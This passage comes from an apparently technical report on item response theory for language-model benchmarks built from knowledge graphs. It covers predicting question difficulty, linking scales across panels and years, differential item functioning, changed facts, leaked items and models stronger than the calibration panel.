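In the opening example, A leads by 15 points on one-hop questions and B leads by 15 points on two-hop questions, so w is 50%. If B led by only 3 points on two-hop questions, w would be 17%, and A would score higher on any mix with more than 17% one-hop questions. If one model leads on both kinds of question, it scores higher on every mix.

Before seeing the results, the evaluator should state which mixes a user might reasonably want, such as 30% to 70% one-hop questions. If no two models that matter tie at any mix in that range, a single score for a stated mix is enough. If two do tie, and each model's lead is more than about two standard errors, the evaluator should report both scores. If the leads are smaller, the evaluator cannot tell from the test which model is better at what, and needs to ask more questions about new facts.

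An evaluator needs stronger evidence to compare tests with different mixes of one-hop and multi-hop questions on one IRT scale. Adding a second ability to the IRT model should barely improve its predictions of hidden answers, and one-hop and multi-hop ability should correlate at close to 1 both among the leading models and across the whole panel. Otherwise, the evaluator should calibrate the two question types on separate scales.

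## Estimating the difficulty of questions that no model has answered

A program can write thousands of graph questions in a few days, but a panel of language models has to answer each one before the evaluator can calibrate it. Calibrating 10,000 new questions on 100 models takes a million answers. The evaluator can instead use questions that a panel has already answered to learn how difficulty depends on a question's features, such as how well known its entities are, and then predict the difficulty of new questions. A prediction helps the evaluator decide which questions to send to the panel, and gives a starting estimate that the panel's answers can correct. It is also the only estimate available for a question that the program writes during a test.

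### The linear logistic test model

In 1973 Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model. It keeps the response formula of the 1PL, but replaces the separate difficulty of each item with a weighted sum of features:

bⱼ = w₀ + w₁xⱼ₁ + w₂xⱼ₂ + … + w_K xⱼ_K

where xⱼₖ is the value of feature k for item j, and the weights w are in logits. Cui and colleagues give the mental operations that a question requires as a typical feature. They point out that experts have to design such features and code them by hand, which is slow. A program that builds questions from a graph already has many of them on record.

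Suppose an evaluator fits the model to calibrated items and gets a starting value of 2.8, a weight of −0.6 for each tenfold increase in the monthly page views of an item's least-viewed entity, and a weight of 0.8 for a second hop. A two-hop item whose least-viewed entity has 10,000 page views a month has a predicted difficulty of 2.8 − 2.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. With a million page views, it would be 0. The model always adds 0.8 for a second hop, whereas under the conjunctive model the increase depends on how hard the two facts are.

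These three weights replace 10,000 separate difficulties, but they also imply that any two items with the same features are equally difficult. That is implausible for facts. Two novelists can have the same number of page views when only one of them had a famous mother. Later versions of the model therefore add an error term:

bⱼ = w₀ + w₁xⱼ₁ + … + w_K xⱼ_K + εⱼ

where εⱼ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ. This σ is the typical error when predicting a new item. It is smaller than the typical gap between predicted and estimated difficulties, because the estimates contain noise from the panel. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.03 and the panel's estimates have a standard error of 0.5, then σ is √(1.03² − 0.5²), or 0.9.

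Omitting the error term also makes the weights look too precise. Suppose 100 independent language models answer 50 one-hop and 50 two-hop items, all with about even chances of success. Without the error term, the weight for the second hop has an estimated standard error of about 0.04. With σ = 0.9, the true standard error is about 0.18, because 50 items of each kind are a small sample however many language models answer them.

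### Combining a prediction with the first answers

Suppose the features predict a difficulty of 1.2 with an error of 0.9, and the first few language models to answer the item suggest 0.4 with a standard error of 0.5. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the best combination weights each figure by one over its squared error:

b = (1.2/0.9² + 0.4/0.5²) / (1/0.9² + 1/0.5²) = 0.59

SE(b) = 1 / √(1/0.9² + 1/0.5²) = 0.44

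When a language model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its answer provides 0.25 units of information about the question's difficulty. A prediction with error σ therefore provides as much information as 4/σ² such answers, which is about five here. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 from answers alone takes at least 16. If the prediction is combined with 16 such answers, it gets 24% of the weight, and after 100 its weight falls below 5%.

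The two figures in this example differ by 0.8 logits, which is unremarkable because the expected standard deviation of the difference is 1.03. A gap of more than about 2 logits would be a good reason to check the answer key.

Predictions are also useful for items that the whole panel fails. If 30 language models of ability 0 all fail an item, its most probable difficulty is 2.4 under a general prior centred on 0, and 2.7 under a prior centred on the predicted difficulty of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The prior still largely determines the estimate, but it now includes information about the item.

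An error of 0.9 is realistic for some kinds of question but optimistic for others. Cui and colleagues predicted Rasch difficulties that they had estimated from the answers of thousands of language models. A language model compared easy and hard questions and proposed short descriptions to use as features, such as whether a problem needs intermediate results for later calculations. Another language model judged which questions fitted each description, and a linear regression weighted the descriptions. On unseen questions, the typical error was 0.76 logits for logic puzzles, 1.44 for school mathematics and 1.60 for the commonsense test WinoGrande. By the formula above, these predictions are as informative as about 7, 2 and 1.5 answers, respectively.

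Scoring a language model on predicted difficulties alone has two further problems. First, unpredicted variation in difficulty flattens the response curve. If σ is 0.9, a language model whose ability is 2 logits above the predicted difficulties answers about 85% of items correctly instead of 88%, and the 1PL estimates its ability as only 1.74 logits above them. Second, items may share prediction errors. If the errors are independent, the mean difficulty of 150 items is off by only about 0.07 logits. But suppose the items use ten relations equally often, and items with the same relation share an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, while σ remains 0.9. The mean is then off by about 0.17 logits, as much as the standard error of an ability estimate from 150 items.

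### Graph features tested on people

Most of the evidence for graph features comes from questions written for people. Seyler, Yahya and Berberich (2016), in *Knowledge Questions from Knowledge Graphs*, trained a classifier on clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Vinu and Kumar (2017), in *Difficulty-level Modeling of Ontology-based Factual Questions*, predicted difficulty separately for experts, intermediate learners and beginners. Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya (2026), in *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation*, used nine signals to predict how many people would choose a wrong option.

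| Study | Source of the difficulties | Questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyler and colleagues | Prize values on a quiz show for people | 500 | 66.4% correct at telling easy from hard |
| Vinu and Kumar | Students' answers or experts' ratings | 520 | 76.9% correct for experts, 79.8% for intermediates, 85% for beginners |
| Şakiroğlu and colleagues | About 38 people's answers per question | 156 | 52% of variance explained; rank correlation 0.64 |

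Seyler and colleagues rely mainly on salience and coherence. Salience is an entity's share of all links between Wikipedia articles. Coherence measures how closely two entities are connected. It is the number of articles that link to both, divided by the number that link to at least one. Barack Obama is highly salient, but few people would think of him when asked which president from Illinois won a Grammy, because he and the award have low coherence.

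Coherence hardly helped. Salience and entity type together gave 65.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and adding coherence raised it to 66.4%, or three more questions out of 500. The task is hard for people too. When three people judged 200 of the lowest- and highest-value clues, their majority verdict matched the prize value 62.5% of the time. Prize values are an indirect but reasonable measure of difficulty, since contestants failed to answer 4.5% of the $200 clues and 25.7% of the $1,000 clues.

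Coherence might matter more for language models, because it can let a model answer a two-hop question in one step. An evaluator who uses coherence to select easy questions would then also select questions that need only one step.

Vinu and Kumar add selectivity, which depends on how many entities fit a description. They argue that its effect depends on the learner. Asking for an American actor in the film *Argo*, instead of any actor in it, gives an expert an extra hint but requires more specific knowledge from a beginner. The data supported using separate measures for experts and beginners, since the measure designed for each group was the least useful feature for the other. Popularity, which they measure by counting links to an entity within the graph, was informative for all three groups of learners.

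Their accuracies are difficult to interpret without knowing how many questions each group found hard. If beginners found 80% of the questions difficult, a program that always predicted "difficult" would be right 80% of the time. They make only limited use of IRT. They assign each group an ability based on its marks and rearrange the 1PL to get an item's difficulty from the group's success rate, but the final output is only a label of high, medium or low. In a further check, about 10% of the questions got no label because the three predictions contradicted one another. For example, "Name a doubly linked list" was predicted to be difficult for experts but not for beginners, which is impossible under the 1PL.

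Şakiroğlu and colleagues come closest to measuring difficulty directly, since they predict the observed share of wrong answers. But they tested on about 31 questions, a fifth of the total, so the rank correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.37 to 0.81. The most useful signal compared how similar the wrong options and the right option were in meaning to the question. Open questions have no wrong options, so much of this accuracy would not carry over to them.

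One of the nine signals was whether a question had one hop or two. Removing it did not make the predictions worse, and removing it along with one other signal raised the variance explained from 52% to 58%. The comparison used the same small test set, so the improvement may be due to chance. The result is also weak evidence about popularity, because every question came from the 40 best-connected entities in a graph of Wikipedia's 100 most viewed articles.

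No language model took any of these tests. Famous entities are probably easier for both people and language models, but the weights could differ greatly between the two. A person may have forgotten a fact that appears in thousands of documents, and a language model may know details from an encyclopaedia article that few people have read.

### KGHaluBench's difficulty score

Robertson and colleagues did use language models. They collected 51,000 scored responses from 34 of them to set the weights for KGHaluBench, whose score for a question about one entity and three of its relations is

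Q_d = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Q_avg − EP_norm)))

Here Q_avg is the average weight of the three relations, EP_norm is the entity's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the steepness of the curve. Popularity combines page views and similar statistics with a weight for the type of entity.

The formula looks like the 2PL, but relation weights replace ability and popularity replaces difficulty. Both replacements describe the question, so the formula has no term for the language model. If α is 5, Q_avg is 0.6 and EP_norm is 0.4, then Q_d is 0.73 for both GPT-5 and an 8-billion-parameter model. In IRT, the chance of a correct answer also depends on the model's ability, so Q_d is not the chance that either model will answer correctly.

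The score is not on the logit scale either. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the hardest possible question scores e^α times as much as the easiest. That ratio is 2.7 if α is 1 and 148 if α is 5. The choice of α therefore controls how strongly the benchmark corrects a language model's accuracy. In a calibrated IRT model, by contrast, the answers determine how far apart two difficulties are once the analyst has fixed the unit.

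Two details of the calculation cause further trouble. First, the relation weights are average scores on past questions, so a high weight should mean an easy relation, yet in the printed formula it raises the difficulty. The final score does point in the right direction, perhaps because the code reverses the weights or because popularity outweighs them. Second, if a response seems to describe the wrong entity, the program replaces the weights of the three relations with the average for that type of entity, so the same question can have two difficulties depending on how a language model answered it.

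The score has some value as a rough indicator of difficulty. Its rank correlation with the points earned was −0.40 on responses that Robertson and colleagues held out. This correlation is weak partly because single responses are noisy, so the correlation with true difficulty is probably stronger. Using the score to adjust accuracy reduced the standard deviation between runs from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points, or about 5%. A larger reduction may not have been possible, since random draws of 150 questions seldom differ much in average difficulty.

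An analyst could build a proper IRT scale from the same 51,000 responses by fitting the linear logistic test model, with an ability for each of the 34 language models and weights for popularity and each relation. This works even if no two language models received the same question, because the same features recur across questions. The fitted model would give difficulties in logits. The analyst would also need several answers to at least some of the questions to separate the item error σ from ordinary chance.

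### The use of IRT in KAQG

KAQG is a system that writes multiple-choice exam questions for people from a knowledge graph. Chen and Shiu (2025), in *KAQG*, describe it as offering "psychometric calibration", and they print the 3PL formula. But the system does not estimate the parameters of that formula from anyone's answers. It scores each question from 1 to 3 on seven features, such as the length of the question, the density of technical terms and the number of plausible wrong options, and calculates

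D = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is a feature's value and w its weight. With seven features and equal weights of 1, D runs from 7 to 21. The program accepts a question if D is close enough to a target D*. Both numbers come from the features, so a match shows that the question has the intended features, not that test-takers will find it as difficult as intended.

D resembles the weighted sum in Fischer's linear logistic test model, which estimates its weights from test-takers' answers and so puts the sum on the same scale as ability. Chen and Shiu instead allow for weights from expert judgement or statistical calibration, but they give no equation that converts D into the b of the 3PL, so a question with D = 14 could have any difficulty in logits.

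Their evaluation does not fill the gap. It compares 90 generated questions with 30 from the ACT, an American college entrance exam, using the proportion of correct answers instead of IRT. In Chen and Shiu's example, which is based on simulated data, average accuracy is 82% for the low difficulty setting, 71% for the medium and 63% for the high, compared with 76% for the ACT questions. These figures are therefore not evidence that real people find the settings different. The questions also come with reading passages, so KAQG is a poor guide to closed-book difficulty even if the settings work.

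### When popularity helps one language model more than another

A single weight for popularity assumes that an entity's popularity makes questions about it easier by the same number of logits for every language model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) provide evidence against this in *Beyond Questions*. They asked language models to list everything they knew about an entity and compared the lists with facts from Wikipedia and other websites. They measured popularity by the number of statements in an entity's Wikidata entry and sampled 200 entities at each of three levels. The table gives the share of reference facts that each language model listed, and the change in logits from the lowest level to the highest.

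| Language model | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more | Change (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 0.08 |

Llama 4 Scout would gain fewer percentage points than GPT-5.4 under the 1PL too, because its success rate is so low. But if popularity added 0.68 logits for both models, Llama's success rate would rise from 7.5% to about 14%, and it actually rises only to 8.1%. The two models' gains differ by 0.60 logits, which is about three standard errors if the 1,000 facts sampled at each level are independent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the facts come from only 200 entities.

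An evaluator who gave both language models the average weight of 0.38 would overestimate GPT-5.4's ability on popular entities by 0.30 logits relative to its ability on obscure ones, and underestimate Llama's by the same amount. The measured gap between the models would therefore change by 0.60 logits when the test switched from obscure entities to popular ones, which is a form of differential item functioning (DIF).

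These figures measure which facts a language model lists in response to an open-ended prompt, rather than how it answers set questions. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 to 10 for less popular ones, so GPT-5.4 may list more facts about famous entities partly because it follows that suggestion. Open-ended listing also seems to understate what Llama knows. Llama's F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage, rose from 0.114 to 0.198 when another prompt asked first for relevant relations and then for the facts under each one. The effect of popularity on answers to direct questions could therefore differ less between language models than the table suggests.

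The evaluator can test this by giving each language model its own popularity weight:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θᵢ + wᵢxⱼ − cⱼ

where xⱼ is the item's popularity, wᵢ is the weight for language model i, and cⱼ is the part of the difficulty that popularity does not explain. The weights need a fixed average, such as zero, because cⱼ can absorb any effect common to all language models. If they barely differ, one popularity weight is enough. If they differ clearly, wᵢ acts as a second ability, and a single scale is safe only for tests with a similar mix of famous and obscure entities.

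### Predicting difficulty from the question's text

The evaluator can also use a language model to extract features from a question's wording. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) run each question through Llama 3 8B to get an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. They predict Rasch difficulty as a weighted sum of those numbers, and fit the weights to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets with about 217,000 questions. This is in effect a linear logistic test model without the error term, using features from a neural network instead of an expert.

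The predicted difficulties fitted the answers about as well, measured by AUC, as difficulties estimated separately for each question, even on held-out data. But AUC is a lenient test here, because differences in ability between the language models would push it above 0.5 even if every question in a dataset had the same predicted difficulty. AUC also does not give the error in logits, which an evaluator needs to combine a prediction with first answers.

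Cui and colleagues report a stricter measure, the share of the variance in difficulty that each method explains on unseen questions. Weighted sums of embeddings from a small Qwen model explained 53% of the variance for logic puzzles, 20% for school mathematics and none for WinoGrande. RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained to predict difficulty, explained 65%, 36% and none, respectively. Adding their descriptive features to RoBERTa raised the figure for mathematics to 47%, so the two kinds of feature contain partly different information. Claude Sonnet 5, a leading language model, was unreliable when asked to judge difficulty from ten examples, explaining between 4% and 8% of the variance on the three tests.

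Predicting difficulty from text is awkward for graph questions because questions from one template differ only in the names, and a name that affects difficulty may be missing. For example, "In which city did Marie Antoinette's mother die?" does not mention Maria Theresa, so an embedding of the question can reflect how well known she is only if the network that produces it identifies her. The graph record names her and can supply her page views. Using both the text and the graph record seems best, though none of these text-based results comes from closed-book questions built by chaining facts.

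Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It writes 64 candidates and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. On test requests, the predicted difficulty differed from the target by 0.15 on average, a comparison much like KAQG's between D and D*. The true difficulty can be much further from the target. In a more direct check, they gave generated safety questions to 35 language models. For the eight models not used in calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions had a correlation of 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original questions. Because there were only eight models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.96.

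Before relying on a predictor, the evaluator should test it on entities absent from the items used to fit it. Random splits of a graph test put questions about Maria Theresa in both the fitting and test sets, and a predictor with thousands of text features can learn that questions about her are easy without learning anything that applies to other people. The error on new entities, measured in logits and separately for one-hop and multi-hop items, is the σ to use when combining predictions with a panel's first answers.

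## Keeping new questions, changed facts and new models on one scale

Suppose an evaluator calibrates 300 graph questions this year and 300 new ones next year, with a different panel of language models each time. Each calibration has its own arbitrary zero, so the evaluator has to link the two scales through questions or language models shared by both calibrations. This works only if those questions or models have stayed the same.

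### Linking through common items

Anchor items are questions that both panels answer. Under the 1PL, the two scales differ only in their zero, so the evaluator needs a single number, the mean shift:

v = mean(b_old) − mean(b_new)

Both means cover only the anchors. Adding v to every difficulty and ability from the new calibration puts them on the old scale. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* calls this mean/mean linking. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the fact behind anchor 3 changes.

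| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new | New difficulty if fact 3 changes | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The correct shift is 0.30. Suppose anchor 3 asks who coaches a football team, and the team has changed coach. Many models still give the old name, so the item's new difficulty is 0.7 instead of −0.2, and the shift falls to 0.12. Every ability estimate from the new test is then 0.18 too low, which is slightly more than the standard error of an estimate from 150 items.

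Dropping anchor 3 brings the shift back to 0.30. Taking the median of the five differences instead of the mean gives 0.20, which removes a little under half the error. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* describes more general robust methods, which limit the influence of anchors whose shifts differ from the rest.

A small panel may not reveal the problem. With two panels of 30 independent language models, the difference between an anchor's two difficulties has a standard error of at least 0.52 logits. Anchor 3 is 0.9 logits away from the average of the other four, which is about 1.5 standard errors. With two panels of 100, the same gap would be about 2.8 standard errors.

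*Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* also gives a version that weights difficulties by their precision, with separate weights for the two calibrations. Separate weights can produce a shift where none exists. A stronger second panel gives more precise estimates for hard items, so the hard anchors count for more in its weighted mean. Giving each anchor the same weight in both calibrations avoids the problem.

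Fixed parameter calibration doesn't need the shift, because the evaluator holds the anchors at their old difficulties while fitting the new items. This puts the new estimates directly on the old scale. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues used this method to add datasets to a benchmark suite one at a time. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted language models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On one suite, the prediction errors were unstable with 25 reference models, and the method became reliable with about 100.

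Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, and no question changed. The results therefore show that errors need not build up over a chain of links, but they don't show that anchors stay valid for years. Fixing the difficulties also makes a changed anchor harder to notice, because the error shifts the ability estimates instead of the anchor's difficulty.

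### When the unit differs too

Under the 2PL, the two scales can also differ in their unit. The mean–sigma method estimates both constants from the anchors:

A = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new)

B = mean(b_old) − A · mean(b_new)

where SD is the standard deviation. Each new ability θ becomes Aθ + B, each difficulty b becomes Ab + B, and each discrimination a becomes a/A. If the difficulties in the table came from a 2PL, A would be 1.07 and B would be 0.31, so a language model with a new ability of 2 would have an old-scale ability of 2.45. With the changed fact, A falls to 1.01 and B to 0.12, and the same model gets 2.13. The error is now 0.32 for this model but only 0.06 for a model with a new ability of −2, so a single bad anchor can also distort the gaps between models.

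Noise also affects A. Suppose the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 in both calibrations, but the standard errors of their estimates are 0.1 in the old one and 0.4 in the new one. The extra noise spreads out the new estimates, so A comes out at about 0.93 instead of 1, and every gap between models on the new test shrinks by about 7%.

Methods that match the anchors' whole response curves depend less on individual difficulties. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for the Duolingo English Test. It starts with a provisional mean–sigma link and removes the tenth of anchors that fit it worst, repeating the removal up to five times. It then chooses A and B to match the remaining anchors' curves, separately for each of 200 posterior draws, so that later estimates include the link's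 uncertainty. Over four quarters of data, the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data.

Each of those quarters had hundreds of thousands of test-takers and tens of thousands of items, so losing some sound anchors hardly mattered. Removing a tenth of the anchors five times discards 41% of them, faulty or not, which is too many to lose from a graph test with 50 anchors. Jewsbury and colleagues also assume that no test-taker appears in two periods, but the same language model may well be in several panels.

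### Linking through common models

Two tests with no items in common can still be linked if some language models answer both. The evaluator computes the shift from the shared models' abilities instead of the anchors' difficulties, which is how ATLAS joined its separately calibrated subsets. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes the mean–sigma version for people who take both tests. If ten language models each answer 150 well-matched items on each test, the shift has a standard error of about 0.07.

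An open-weight model can take the old and new tests with the same weights, so it doesn't learn or forget between them as people do. But its knowledge stops at a fixed date, which causes trouble when the new test covers later events. Suppose the two tests are linked through models that take both, and 30% of the new questions concern events after those models' training data ends. A model that would have scored 50% misses all of these questions and scores 35%, which lowers its apparent ability by 0.62 logits. The linking calculation counts that drop as extra test difficulty, so newer models that know the recent facts get ability estimates about 0.62 logits too high.

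Ten shared models are also too few to check whether the old and new tests use the same unit. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record of AI progress and compared old and new benchmarks using the systems tested on both. If the slope between the two sets of results is 1, adding a constant is enough to align them. If the slope is 1.1, a gap of 2 units on the old test becomes 2.2 on the new one.

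Seven systems have results on two versions of a benchmark by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The slope between the two sets of results was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so converting between versions by adding a constant would misstate progress. Six systems have scores on both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope between those scores was 1.31 in raw percentages and 0.98 in log-odds. The log-odds slope is only weak evidence that the units match, because its interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16.

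Costa calculates that with so few systems, each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure was at least about 25%. To detect a departure of 10%, the evaluator would need about 23 to 31 common systems, assuming the same noise and the same spread of scores. Doubling the spread cuts the required number to roughly a quarter, so a few very weak and very strong models help more than many in the middle.

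### Differential item functioning

A group of models that does worse on every item may just have lower ability, so a test for differential item functioning (DIF) looks for items that are unusually hard for one group even after allowing for ability. With the 1PL, the evaluator calibrates each group separately, links the two scales through anchors and computes

z = (b₂ + v − b₁) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where b₁ and b₂ are the item's difficulties in the two groups and v is the shift. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is suspicious for one item chosen in advance. A search through hundreds of items needs a stricter limit.

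The Mantel–Haenszel test needs no separate calibrations. It sorts language models into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. If group 1 has Rₖ right and Wₖ wrong answers in band k, group 2 has rₖ right and wₖ wrong, and the band has Tₖ models, the pooled odds ratio is

α = Σₖ (Rₖwₖ / Tₖ) / Σₖ (Wₖrₖ / Tₖ)

An α of 1 means no DIF. *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that the DIF test implicitly assumes that all items other than the one being tested are free of DIF. If a fifth of the items in a knowledge-graph test favour one company's models, matching on the total score will make some of the neutral items appear to favour other companies' models.

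#### Model families

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They simulated 5,000 response matrices without differential item functioning (DIF) to set a limit that items would rarely exceed by chance. When they matched models on one overall score, 13 items exceeded the limit. When they matched separately on direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one item did.

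Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from using one ability score where the test needed several. Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate scores, because they come from the same items, could also absorb real differences between the developers.

The groups were also small, with 21 and 11 models. Even under ideal conditions, the difference in an item's difficulty between groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.74 logits. Testing all 398 items while holding the overall false-positive rate at 5% would usually miss differences below about 2.8 logits.

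The evaluator can gain precision by testing graph questions in sets chosen in advance, such as all questions about Chinese culture. The average over 40 such questions would have a standard error of about 0.12 if the questions and models were independent. Single facts are less informative because models from one family often happen to know the same obscure facts.

#### Knowledge cut-off dates

Models with later cut-offs are usually also stronger, so a Mantel–Haenszel band may contain only old models or only new ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) had a similar problem with languages, and the test gave no result for about 32% of item-language combinations.

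A graph often records when a fact became true, which allows a more direct test:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θᵢ − bⱼ − δxᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if the fact behind item j is more recent than model i's cut-off and 0 otherwise, and δ is the penalty in logits. Each language model answers questions about facts from before and after its own cut-off, so the evaluator does not have to find old and new models of equal ability. The evaluator can repeat the fit with cut-offs moved a few months earlier to see whether facts from just before the actual cut-off are also unusually hard, as one would expect if few documents mention them yet.

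#### Languages

In November 2026, Dhar and colleagues tested for DIF between English and other languages on two translated benchmarks. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining items, allowing for about 5% false discoveries.

| Benchmark | Languages compared with English | Items with a significant shift | Range across languages | Mean size of shift |
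|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 10 | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU (exam questions) | 6 | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

Across both benchmarks, the average shift changes the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. Swahili had the highest share of shifted items on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

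The percentages exclude the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose because they were stable in the same data. If no anchor shifts, the shares fall to about 36% and 24% of all items. The shifts might also be smaller for models larger than those in their panel. Even so, reusing a graph question's English difficulty after translating it would be unsafe.

These shifts could also affect the finding by Zhang and colleagues that local languages give better access to local culture. Their IRT model assumes that translation leaves difficulty unchanged, but the cultural questions were translated into English and the culture-neutral ones from English into the local languages. If translation makes questions harder, the cultural questions become harder in English and the neutral ones become harder in the local languages. Both effects increase the local language's apparent advantage on cultural questions.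 Native speakers checked the translations into English, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Different DIF tests can also identify different items as having shifted. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* chose its anchors with one statistic and checked them with two others. The item rankings from those two correlated with the first statistic's ranking at only 0.36 and 0.24. An evaluator should therefore compute the link with more than one set of anchors.

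### Facts that change

The evaluator can find many changed facts without testing any model. Each item's record lists its triples, so a program can compare them with every new release of the graph and flag any triple with a different, missing or additional object. A person then has to decide whether the world changed or an editor corrected an error. In either case, the revised question counts as a new item.

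Questions with more hops go out of date sooner. If 2% of the facts in a graph change each year, independently of one another, about 6% of one-hop questions and 11% of two-hop questions will have changed after three years. One fact can also affect several anchors. If the five earlier questions about Marie Antoinette and Maria Theresa were all anchors, a correction to Maria Theresa's place of death would affect four of them. A robust link would then probably treat the one unaffected anchor as the outlier.

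An outdated answer key should produce much the same pattern in the response matrix as any other wrong key. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* cites Land and Bikel (2026), who use IRT to find likely labelling errors and ambiguous items.

Even a question with a fixed date can drift in difficulty. For example, the name of Peru's president in 2012 may appear more or less often in later models' training data. Comparing triples does not reveal this drift, so the evaluator also has to check the anchors' difficulties in each new calibration.

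### Leaked items

Leaked anchors make new models look better than they are, the opposite of the effect of an outdated fact. If a language model would otherwise score 50% on the anchors but has memorised the answers to 20% of them, it scores 60%, which raises its estimated ability by 0.41 logits. If many models in the new panel were exposed to the anchors, the anchors look easier, the shift grows, and every model on the new test gets a higher ability estimate, including those that were not exposed.

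A model that learns the facts in a public graph from Wikidata or Wikipedia does know them. But training on the test items teaches a model only those particular facts, not the thousands of others that the items are supposed to represent. Its answers are then correct but no longer a fair sample of what it knows.

The evaluator can check for this by drawing fresh items with the same procedure and comparing each model's ability on the published and fresh items. With 300 well-matched items of each kind, the difference has a standard error of about 0.16, so a gain of 0.41 would be about 2.5 standard errors. The evaluator needs to estimate the fresh items' difficulties from a panel of models that have seen neither set, such as open-weight models released before the first test.

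Often nobody knows which models have seen the items. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) covers cases where the analyst doesn't know in advance what the groups are or which anchors are sound, and it cites work that uses DIF to detect people who saw exam questions beforehand. Such methods must infer the groups from the answers, so they are unlikely to work well with a panel of 30 models.

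### Models stronger than any in the panel

A language model that answers every item correctly has no finite ability estimate under maximum likelihood, and estimates become less precise well before a model reaches a perfect score. With 150 items, the standard error is 0.16 when the items match the model's ability and 0.38 when the model is 3 logits above them.

Zhou and colleagues calculate a headroom score for each item, the slope of its response curve at the highest ability observed so far. A slope near zero can mean that the best model almost always succeeds, so the item has little left to measure. It can also mean that the best model almost always fails, and then the item may be the most useful one for future models. The evaluator should therefore check an item's difficulty before retiring it.

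#### Adding items beyond the panel's range

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduces Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which writes new items for models outside the ability range of a panel of nine language models. It was built for refusals, instruction following and resistance to flattery, not for factual questions. The panel answered between 183 and 416 anchor items in each category, with 40 attempts at each item. A new model first answers anchors whose difficulties stay fixed. If its ability lies outside the panel's range, a search program combines simple requests with features that make them harder, until the model succeeds on about half of its attempts. The panel then answers about 50 of these new items, and its answers determine their difficulties, with the panel's abilities held fixed.

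In the category for refusing harmful requests, the panel's abilities ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated ability was 3.60 from the anchors alone and 3.28 after the new items were added. That change is more than ten times the stated standard error of 0.03, which was calculated as if the item difficulties were known exactly. For another model in a different category, the final estimate was 2.96 or 2.35, depending on which anchors Wang and colleagues included.

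The new items are hard to place on the scale because the nine reference models seldom answer them correctly. At a difficulty of 3.28, each model has between a 2% and a 10% chance of success under the 1PL, so the estimate depends on the far end of the response curve, where two-hop questions don't follow the 1PL. In the earlier example with two facts of difficulty 0, calibrating the question on a weak panel gave it a difficulty of 1.55. Questions calibrated this way would make a model with a true ability of 2 appear to have an ability of about 2.8.

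Few single factual questions will have a success rate near 50%, because a language model usually either knows a fact or doesn't. The evaluator can instead look for a class of facts, such as the birthplaces of painters with a certain number of page views, of which the model knows about half. Predicted difficulties can suggest where to look. The final difficulties should come from a panel that includes several new models of similar strength, because weaker models would provide little more than a lower bound on difficulty.

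#### Using only the items that still separate models

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) re-estimates every model's ability using only the old items that are unsaturated. An item is saturated if the three most capable models from the previous half-year all answer it correctly. The item parameters stay at the values from one 2PL fit to all the answers, and multiple-choice items have a fixed guessing floor. This method puts models from different half-years on a common scale.

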